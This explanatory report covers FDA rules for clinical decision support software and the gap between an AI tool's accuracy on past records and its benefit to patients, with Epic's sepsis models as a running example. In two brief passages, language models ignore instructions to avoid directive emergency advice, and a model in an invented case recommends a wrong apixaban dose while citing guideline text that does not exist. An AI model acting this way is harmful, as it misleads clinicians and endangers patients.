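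In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency also worries that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and so follow bad advice or miss what the system did not flag.

In 2022 the FDA had placed both concerns under the third criterion, where the statute doesn't mention time. They fit better under the fourth, because reviewing something takes time. The text of 6 January moved them there, but the National Law Review noted that it still ruled out time-critical software under the third criterion in at least one place, and suggested that this might be an oversight. On 29 January the FDA deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions. As Covington points out, the agency still regulates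 software for urgent decisions and still does not define "time-critical".

### Small changes that turn a tool into a device

The FDA illustrates its enforcement policy with pairs of similar tools. It would oversee the tools in the second column as devices, but not those in the first.

| Left alone | Overseen as a device | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
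| The same long-term prediction | Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | Unaccepted input |
| Drafts a summary and diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings | Image analysis |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Urgency and input |

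The tools that predict long-term and 24-hour cardiovascular risk could use the same four inputs. A doctor who receives the long-term estimate can repeat the blood test, ask about family history and discuss treatment at the next appointment, but a doctor who receives a 24-hour warning has to decide immediately. This is a sensible reason to treat the tools differently, but Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the FDA gives no cut-off. A company whose tool predicts risk over the next month therefore has to guess whether it is exempt.

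In the radiology pair, the exempted tool works from text that the radiologist has just written. The radiologist has seen the images and can easily notice if the draft summary contradicts the findings. The software does not analyse the images, so its draft cannot reveal a tumour that the radiologist missed. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute identifies two uses of interest in radiology that he says reverse the FDA's 2022 position.

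Sepsis alarms have no exempt version. The FDA lists software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert a clinician as a device, because it produces a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. On this reading, the alerts from COMPOSER and the Epic Sepsis Model both count as device functions, even though a nurse or doctor decides how to respond. COMPOSER shows the main factors behind its score, but this would not exempt it, because the FDA doubts that clinicians have time to weigh them. COMPOSER's use of hourly vital signs might also rule out an exemption, since it could count as analysing a pattern.

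### Being able to check and actually checking

A vendor can meet the fourth criterion with documentation even if no clinician reads it. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing, which could at least show whether clinicians understand the material, but it does not generally require it. The exemption also does not depend on how many patients a clinician sees in an hour. In several examples, the FDA assumes that the professional will have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies behind a recommendation.

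The exemption does not depend on evidence of benefit. The FDA recommends that vendors describe their validation results, but it sets no minimum accuracy and does not ask for a trial. A vendor that reports mediocre results on old records could have a better claim to exemption than one that keeps excellent results secret.

The exemption makes sense if exempt software is like a reference book, which doctors consult and judge for themselves. A pharmacist who receives a warning about two drugs can look up the interaction, and it would be wasteful for a regulator to examine every such rule. A learned risk score is harder to check. If the software puts a patient's cardiovascular risk at 14%, the doctor can confirm that the weight, blood pressure and test result are correct, but needs good calibration data from similar patients to tell whether the risk is really 14% or closer to 5%. The clinician's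 review therefore depends on the quality of the validation, which the exemption leaves to the vendor.

Gonzalez and Newberger generally favour lighter regulation but share part of this concern. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated the software, and they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) responds to the relaxed rules by calling for research to keep up with deployment.

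As a safeguard, the statute lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring an exempt function back under regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the software's recommendations, and in what setting they use it. These factors reflect actual practice much more closely than the fourth criterion does. But the procedure requires a published proposal, at least 30 days for comments and a final order, so it suits known problems better than routine checking.

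### Has the FDA narrowed the exemption too far?

Other critics think the FDA regulates too much. In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, a response to the 2022 version, the law firm King & Spalding argues that software meets the third criterion if it simply supports a professional or provides recommendations. That wording doesn't exclude a risk score, a single recommendation or urgent advice. Baumhardt and colleagues made a similar argument and expected the guidance to bring many more products under regulation. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the FDA had departed from the Cures Act.

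There is a strong textual argument for exempting risk scores. A doctor can treat "high risk of heart disease" as one consideration among many, which seems to be what supporting a professional means. According to Covington, the FDA seems to have placed significant weight on the plural "recommendations" in the statute when it excluded tools that give a single recommendation. The plural is weak support for requiring a list. The 2026 version of the guidance removes much of the practical burden through enforcement discretion, which leaves the disputed interpretation in place.

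Critics also object to the FDA's evidence on automation bias. Cooley points out that the agency still cites only one article, which an aeronautics institute published in 2004, before smartphones were widespread, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers. One old paper from another field is a weak basis for a rule that affects a whole class of medical software. However, the concern could still be valid, and researchers have since run experiments on physicians, which a later section covers. Experience with urgent decisions also does not show that physicians can evaluate a program's reasoning at the same speed.

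### Reviewing the reasoning of a language model

The 2026 guidance mentions AI only as one of the methods a vendor might disclose. It is unclear how the fourth criterion applies to a large language model that writes a different answer for each patient.

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that such models fail the criterion for three reasons. A model's explanation is generated text, not a record of the computation that produced the recommendation. The model's citations may be invented or may not support the claim. A single confident answer can also hide how uncertain the model was.

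Xu illustrates this with an invented patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of 1.7 mg/dL. Her doctor asks a language model for a dose of the clot-preventing drug apixaban. Under the prescribing information, the dose should be reduced to 2.5 mg twice daily if a patient meets at least two of three conditions, which are age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. She meets all three, but the model recommends the full 5 mg and quotes guideline text that does not exist. The busy doctor finds the explanation convincing and approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

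Whether the doctor could have reviewed the basis depends on what "basis" means. If it means the computation inside the model, no clinician can review it, and the same is true of many older machine-learning tools. The FDA's list of disclosures suggests that it means the patient's data, the medical sources and the validation results. In that case, the apixaban recommendation is easy to review, because the three numbers are in the chart and comparing them with the drug's label might take a minute.

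The less demanding meaning seems more workable, but it only helps if the clinician reads the label itself and not the model's account of it. Software could make this easier by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it, much as the FDA suggests for drug-interaction alerts. Links are less useful when the model has drawn a diagnosis from a long record, because its mistake may be leaving out a fact.

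General-purpose models are also difficult to keep within the exemption. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support a professional's judgment without giving specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then presented five emergencies, including sepsis and cardiac arrest, five times each. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in every response and Llama-3 in 52%. Both stayed within the rules in their final answers about preventive care. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a vendor would need to test this.

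The FDA has begun to consider the problem. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October. The accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle when a generative AI function counts as a device, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

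The FDA's discussion paper treats informing and directing as two ends of a continuum. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a chat may start with general information and become more directive with each reply. According to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

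The FDA also asks whether a tool is riskier when used by a generalist than by a specialist, and Arnold & Porter report that the agency links the user's ability to evaluate an output to the exemption's independent-review criterion. A cardiologist who prescribes apixaban every day might spot a wrong dose immediately, while a doctor who rarely prescribes it would have to look up the right one.

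## Why does accuracy on past records not show that a tool helps patients?

Keane and Topol coined the term "AI chasm" in 2018 for the gap between an algorithm's accuracy and its clinical value, according to *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026).

An accurate alert helps a patient only if doctors learn something new from it, act on it, and the earlier treatment makes a difference. Suppose 100 patients develop a dangerous infection and an alert flags 60 of them. If doctors are already treating 45 of those, they learn something new from only 15 of the alerts. If they act on ten of those 15, and earlier treatment saves one patient in ten, the alert saves one life. A test on past records measures the 60 but usually can't measure the later numbers, and several common flaws can make even the 60 wrong.

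### Selected cases

Developers need test cases with a clear answer, and some patients' cases are clearer than others. A developer who tests a cancer detector on 500 proven cancers and 500 normal scans leaves out the ambiguous scans, where a radiologist would most want help. A tool's accuracy changes with the mix of patients, which statisticians call a spectrum effect.

The AUROC is especially sensitive to the mix of patients because it is an average over pairs, each with one patient who has the condition and one who doesn't. A sepsis model might give the septic patient the higher score in 70% of pairs with another seriously ill patient, and in 98% of pairs with someone who has a minor complaint, such as a sprained ankle. On a ward full of seriously ill people, its AUROC is 0.70. In a group where four-fifths of the patients without sepsis have minor complaints and the rest are seriously ill,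 its AUROC is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70, or about 0.92, even though the model is no better at telling sepsis from other serious illnesses.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.92 among patients the emergency department sent home, who made up 68% of visits, and 0.75 among those it admitted. About 10% of admitted patients had sepsis, compared with 0.3% of those sent home, so the model was worse at ranking patients in the group that most needed monitoring.

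Exclusions can have a similar effect. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice in their 2026 study of four health systems and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. The researchers chose a threshold at which the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the removed cases count as missed, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

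A reader can often detect selection by comparing the number of eligible patients with the number analyzed, and by asking for separate results from the kind of ward that will use the tool.

### Outcome labels that are wrong or depend on the test

To score a model, testers need to know who had the disease. When they use old records, they often have to rely on a substitute, such as a billing code or a rule that combines laboratory results with prescriptions. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits and counted 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases. The model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. None of the three definitions is the single correct one, so a vendor could quote any of these figures in good faith.

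A label can also have the wrong time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, the definition Epic used for its second model. A model that warns three hours before that onset counts as early, even if a good doctor would have begun treatment four hours before the warning. Eight cases are too few to rely on the 7.0-hour average as an exact figure, but the median warning Dutta and colleagues measured came only 3.4 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

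Some labels measure something other than what the tool is meant to judge. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployments in which success on tests did not carry over into use. In one, a program selected patients by their cost to the insurer, as a stand-in for how much care they needed, and enrolled too few Black patients. Such a program can predict cost very accurately and still fail to select the patients who most need care.

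Errors are hardest to see when the tool affects the recorded diagnoses used to judge it. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a tool flags 50 of them, so its true sensitivity is 50%. Doctors order the confirming test for every flagged patient but for only half of the others. The records then contain only 75 cases, because the 25 untested patients are counted as healthy. The tool flagged 50 of those 75, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%.

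Sepsis-3 is open to this problem because researchers applying it to records count a patient as a case only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have prompted such orders and inflated the model's accuracy. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after each hospital switched models. Physicians can also review a random sample of charts, including those of patients the tool did not flag. Testers should also repeat the analysis under a second definition of sepsis, since a result that holds under only one may reflect the definition more than the patients' condition.

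### Information from after the decision

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that would not be available, or would no longer be useful, at the moment someone needs the prediction. Developers can easily cause it by accident because a database stores a patient's whole stay together. If a developer is careless about timestamps, the model may use Thursday's prescription to predict Wednesday's diagnosis.

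Free text leaks the outcome in subtler ways. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) examined language models that use clinical notes to predict whether a patient will soon go home. The models relied on explicit discharge wording. For example, a note about arranging transport home would reveal a decision staff had already made. When the researchers suppressed such cues, accuracy fell modestly in several settings, but the predicted probabilities became better calibrated and less overconfident. The researchers regard the lower scores as more realistic.

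A model can also learn from doctors' suspicions, even if it uses only data recorded before the diagnosis. A doctor who orders a blood culture probably suspects an infection, and the order enters the record before the diagnosis does. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) urges hospitals to find out which clinical stage and which sources a model's accuracy comes from. If it comes from doctors' orders, the model will perform better when a doctor already suspects the illness than when nobody does.

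Testers can check for leakage by removing the suspect inputs and measuring how far accuracy falls. They can learn more by discarding every prediction made after clinicians began to act. Researchers did this for the most widely used sepsis model in the United States.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company had built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which scored patients by adding up weighted facts from their records, including whether they were receiving antibiotics. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

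*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic recommended, sensitivity was 33%, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert, so clinicians would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

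Doctors were already giving timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model flagged. The other 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases, were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the two sets of figures differed in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

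This was a single hospital, and results elsewhere varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure came from another test at Michigan, which was deliberately harder.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model three times on records of 77,582 hospitalisations between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They first used all its predictions up to discharge, then only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before the first sign that a clinician had suspected sepsis. That sign could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (blood lactate rises when organs are short of oxygen).

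| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The accuracy in the first row looks excellent, but it includes predictions about patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, the model does no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the formal criteria, so even a model that warned before "onset" would usually have flagged sepsis they already suspected.

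Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. Any model has less information to use early in a stay. The typical record held 22 orders when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it did rely on clinicians' behaviour, but early prediction is also difficult. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients who never developed sepsis often had more hours in which to reach a high one.

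Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different technique, gradient-boosted trees, and each health system trains it on local records before switching it on. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. Across the four health systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. When they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new model's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. This is much higher than 0.47, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

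Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis, but limiting the scores to those from before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. This may be the most important comparison, because a lactate order was the most common first sign of suspicion in the Kamran study. False alarms were also frequent. The threshold that best balanced them against missed cases flagged 21% of all visits, and about one flag in nine was right.

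The second model seems considerably better, but neither study measured whether it helped patients. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first model in August 2025, according to Epic's figures in the Wong study.

### Different hospitals and later years

Even a model with clean inputs and sound labels can fail on new data, because hospitals treat different patients, use different machines, and record the same fact differently. Any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use is called dataset shift.

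*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which five models for chronic kidney disease all scored a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on an internal test but between 0.48 and 0.58 on 100 patients from a different source. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of people in the first dataset and 23.7% in the second, which also lacked seven of the 24 inputs. The researchers rightly call this a stress test rather than an estimate of how the models would do in a clinic, since few hospitals would run a model with almost a third of its inputs missing. Still, the internal score did not show how poorly the models would do on other data. A perfect AUROC is itself a reason for suspicion, because real diagnosis is rarely that easy.

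The correct answer sometimes differs from one group of patients to another. IBM publicised agreement of up to 96% between its Watson for Oncology program and a panel of specialists on lung cancer cases. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a later Korean study in which the treatment Watson recommended matched the doctors' choice in 48.9% of colon cancer cases, and in about 20% of patients aged 70 or over. The two studies covered different cancers, so their figures are not directly comparable. Local guidelines, insurance rules and patients' ages all affected which treatment the Korean doctors preferred. Counting options that Watson listed only "for consideration" as agreement raised the overall Korean figure to 65.8%.

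Shift over time can be harder to notice because the software is still running in the same place. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work on the first Epic model during the Covid-19 pandemic. The model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had Covid, but the number of alerts differed greatly. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the large change in its nurses' workload.

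Hospitals can detect shift by comparing new inputs with the training data, counting missing values and checking calibration at regular intervals. Dutta and colleagues plotted weekly accuracy during their silent trial and found no drift, though the trial lasted less than six months. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis alert, checks each patient's record against its training data and labels unusual records indeterminate.

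Local training, which Epic now uses, reduces the problem, but it also means that two hospitals with "the Epic model" have models with different internal settings. A good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the other than it would be for a drug.

### A threshold from somewhere else

An alert threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have received many more alarms with Michigan's. The scores were not interchangeable even though all four sites had trained the model on their own patients.

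Differences in prevalence are one cause, as the PPV formula implies. A developer who picked a threshold on the kidney dataset in which 62.5% of people had the disease would get far more false alarms than expected on the dataset in which 23.7% did.

The same thing can happen inside one hospital. In the Massachusetts trial, the best-balanced threshold was 9 for all visits and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Even at 18, more than a third of these patients would have set off the alert. So a hospital that plans to use a sepsis alert on its wards would learn little from a threshold chosen using all visits.

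This is one of the easier faults to find, because a hospital can run the tool silently for a short time and count how many patients would trigger the alert and how many of those are sick. If the tool's documentation gives an expected rate of 5 alerts per 100 patients and the ward gets 20, the threshold needs review before nurses see any alerts.

### Predictions that change what happens

All the flaws so far would disappear with perfect data. The next problem would not, because it comes from using the tool.

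Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care, so its PPV is 40%. When the hospital switches it on, nurses and doctors respond to the alert and prevent half of those deteriorations. Only 20 of the 100 patients now deteriorate, so the measured PPV falls to 20% even though the alert is helping patients. A manager who looked only at PPV might turn the alert off, and 20 more of every 100 such patients would then deteriorate.

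*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same pattern in hospital readmission, where a high-risk prediction triggers extra help, which prevents the readmission. PPV would also fall if the model had become worse, and a hospital can't tell the two explanations apart using records from after the launch without some estimate of what would have happened without the extra help.

One remedy is to keep a group of patients who don't receive the extra help. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that a randomised control group gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, and that pausing the intervention can too. Both mean withholding help from some people the model flags as at risk, which is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the help works.

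Retraining the model on the new records can make things worse. Because only 20% of patients of this kind deteriorate in those records, the retrained model would lower their scores and stop flagging them. Staff would then stop responding, and the deteriorations would return. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this kind of naive updating can degrade a model, which is a particular concern in health care.

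In the alert example, doctors gave more care to patients with a poor outlook. With burdensome or scarce treatments, they may instead favour the patients they expect to do well, which is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who would have benefited.

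An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the AUROC. Of 200 patients, 100 have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy affects survival only in the patients with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
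| Total deaths | 100 | 120 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, partly because the model predicted that they would, and their deaths make the model appear more accurate. A hospital that checked the AUROC after the launch would see an improvement.

Whether a rise or fall in the AUROC indicates harm therefore depends on whom doctors treat now and whom they treated before. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model now splits patients into two groups.

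| Whom doctors treat when they use the model | Before the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | They treated no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | They treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | They treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | They treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |

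The deterioration alert belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy model in the last. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is not a practical guide to monitoring. But it shows that measuring accuracy after launch cannot replace measuring patient outcomes. Measuring accuracy before launch cannot replace it either, because the conditions for harm do not depend on how well the model performed on historical data, including data from other hospitals.

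van Amsterdam and colleagues add a result about calibration that sounds paradoxical. If a model is well calibrated on the old records and remains so after doctors start using it, then in their setting it was useless for the decision. The reasoning is simple. If 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived with radiotherapy, and 40% still survive without it, the change in treatment had no effect on survival. "Useless" is too strong as a general verdict, however. Stopping a treatment that doesn't prolong life would still spare patients its side effects, which the model never tried to predict.

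Historical records also reflect the quality of past care. If doctors once gave a group of patients poor care and those patients did badly, an accurate model will predict that similar patients will do badly too. If doctors then withhold treatment because of that prediction, they continue the earlier neglect on the basis of a score.

### Cases that someone has already worked out

Language models often do well on written cases, such as exam questions and published reports. Whoever writes such a case usually knows the diagnosis and includes the facts that lead to it. A clinician with a real patient has to find those facts, for example by thinking to ask about recent travel or order an unusual blood test, and that is much of the work of diagnosis.

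In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (October 2026), Ling tried to measure how much diagnosis with hindsight differs from diagnosis without it. The main experiment used the language model DeepSeek V3.2 and began with 320 written cases. Ling kept 181, almost all of those that the model could diagnose correctly from the full text, so that a lack of medical knowledge could not explain later failures. In the foresight condition, the model started with only the patient's initial presentation and requested further information one piece at a time. In the hindsight condition, the same model read the finished case without its diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh run of the model then tried to reach the diagnosis from those facts alone.

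After three requests, the model was right in 33.1% of cases with foresight and 73.5% with hindsight. After twelve, the figures were 52.5% and 77.3%.

Part of the gap arose because many requests produced nothing new. A quarter asked for a fact the model already had, and another 16% asked for something not in the case. Three requests yielded about two new facts on average. But when Ling cut the hindsight list to the same number of facts, it still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. Letting the model choose questions from a menu instead of writing its own did not help. In 65% of cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact ranked first in hindsight. Adding that fact to a failed case corrected the diagnosis far more often than adding another fact from the same case.

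The hindsight figure is an unfair target for anyone because a model that has read all the results can choose the one test that came back abnormal, while a doctor has to order tests before seeing the results. Ling did not test any doctors on these cases, so the study can't establish whether their gap would be smaller. The pattern was similar with three other models on a shared set of 59 cases, though the result for one of the four models was compatible with no difference. A better method of asking questions raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points on a separate set of 200 cases, which suggests that developers can narrow the gap.

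The finding matters for tools such as AI Consult in Nairobi, which comments on what the clinician has typed. Its prompt about a baby's raised heart rate led Vyonne Njeri to find his heart defect, but the tool could flag the heart rate only because someone had measured it. Testing a model on complete notes doesn't show how well it would perform if the clinician had missed the crucial sign. Testers can check this by giving the model the facts of each case in the order they arrived and comparing its answers with those it gives to the full text.

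### What goes wrong in the clinic

Some causes of failure are not in any dataset because they concern a clinic's rooms, its internet connection or its patients' travel costs. The best-known example comes from Thailand, where Google tested a program that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The program had performed about as well as specialists on stored images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics that used it.

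The program rejected poor-quality photographs, including 21% of the first 1,838 images. This was a sensible precaution, but many clinics had no room dark enough to take good photographs. Nurses then had to retake the photograph or send the patient to a specialist on another day, sometimes for an eye that looked healthy to them. Clinics also had to upload each image over the internet, so queues grew where the connection was slow. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients instead of the 200 it had expected.

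The software's speed also caused a problem. Patients had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, but now they could learn within minutes that they needed to visit a distant hospital. Some nurses discouraged them from joining the study because they thought the journey would be a hardship. More accurate software would not have solved any of these problems. The Google team found them by spending time in clinics, and could adjust the procedures during the study.

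Clinicians still leave good software unused, even now that the programs and cameras of 2020 are out of date. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, of two AI tools that write up the doctor's notes. Doctors used them in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those with access never tried their tool. A decision-support tool that could prevent 30 errors in 1,000 visits would prevent about ten if clinicians opened it equally rarely, assuming the errors are spread evenly. This estimate leaves out how clinicians respond to the advice they do read.

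### What retrospective tests do well

Past records are still the best place to start. A team with access to a hospital's database can test a model on tens of thousands of patients in weeks, for little more than the cost of the analysts' time, and no patient receives worse care if the model is useless. A prospective study of the same size might take years.

Old records are also the only practical source of evidence on many rare conditions. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, researchers would have to enrol about a million people to observe 100 cases, but several hospitals could find that many by pooling their archives. With old records, testers can run competing models on the same patients, as Kamran and colleagues did with their simple comparison model, or rerun one model under three definitions of sepsis.

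Much of the case against the first Epic model came from retrospective work. The 2021 study and the Kamran study used existing records to find, without a trial, that the model missed most cases and added little before doctors acted. If a tool clearly fails on suitable past data from before treatment began, that is often reason enough to stop, but success justifies only the next, more expensive test.

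Large archives also let researchers check whether a model works less well for some groups of patients, if those groups contain enough cases. The Massachusetts data included 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics, and under one definition of sepsis, only one of them had it. The model's AUROC for this group was 0.04, which means only that it gave that one woman a lower score than almost all the others.

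## Which prospective studies can show that a tool works?

When a tool does well on old records, the next step is to fix a study plan and then test the tool on patients as they arrive. The simplest prospective studies can only show that the tool gives accurate answers in time to be useful. To show that patients do better because of the tool, researchers need a fair comparison with similar patients whose clinicians did not have it.

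### Silent trials

Before a silent trial, in which clinicians do not see the model's output, developers freeze the model's software and thresholds. Much of the effort then goes into getting the right live data to the model. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe a program that manages this for pathology departments. Hospitals in New York and Munich have used it to test a lung cancer model called EAGLE.

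At set intervals, the program searches the laboratory's records for new eligible cases and finds their scanned tissue slides. For each slide, it computes a key from the slide's identity and location and the model's name and version. It skips any slide whose key it has already processed, so overlapping searches do not count anyone twice. It sends the other slides to the model and stores the score, the time taken and any error for each. Later information, such as a genetic test result, can go into the same file.

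Researchers can use this log to find failures unrelated to the model's accuracy. The search may miss eligible patients, a slide may be unavailable, or the score may arrive after the doctor has decided. Live data also prevent leakage from later records, which do not exist yet when the model makes its prediction.

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a silent trial of EAGLE at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. EAGLE uses an ordinary stained slide to estimate whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of first treatment. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, so the hospital also runs a rapid test, which uses up part of a very small tissue sample. The researchers wanted to know how many rapid tests EAGLE could replace. They used 374 earlier samples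 to choose two cut-off scores. The laboratory could assume there was no mutation below the lower score and that there was one above the higher score, so only samples in between would need the rapid test.

They then kept the thresholds fixed for 197 new samples over four months. The AUROC was 0.89, almost the same as on the earlier samples. With the loosest of three pairs of thresholds, EAGLE would have made 43% of rapid tests unnecessary, as predicted. With the strictest pair, the reduction would have been 18% instead of the expected 25%. EAGLE's result was ready after a median of 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test.

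The laboratory did not skip any rapid tests, so these savings are projections that assume doctors would follow the rule. The trial was also small. With the loosest thresholds, 96.3% of the samples classed as negative had no mutation, slightly more than the rapid test's past record of 95.4%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the process could have missed a mutation in about one to seven of every 100 such patients. The researchers say definitive evidence would require a trial in which EAGLE guides treatment.

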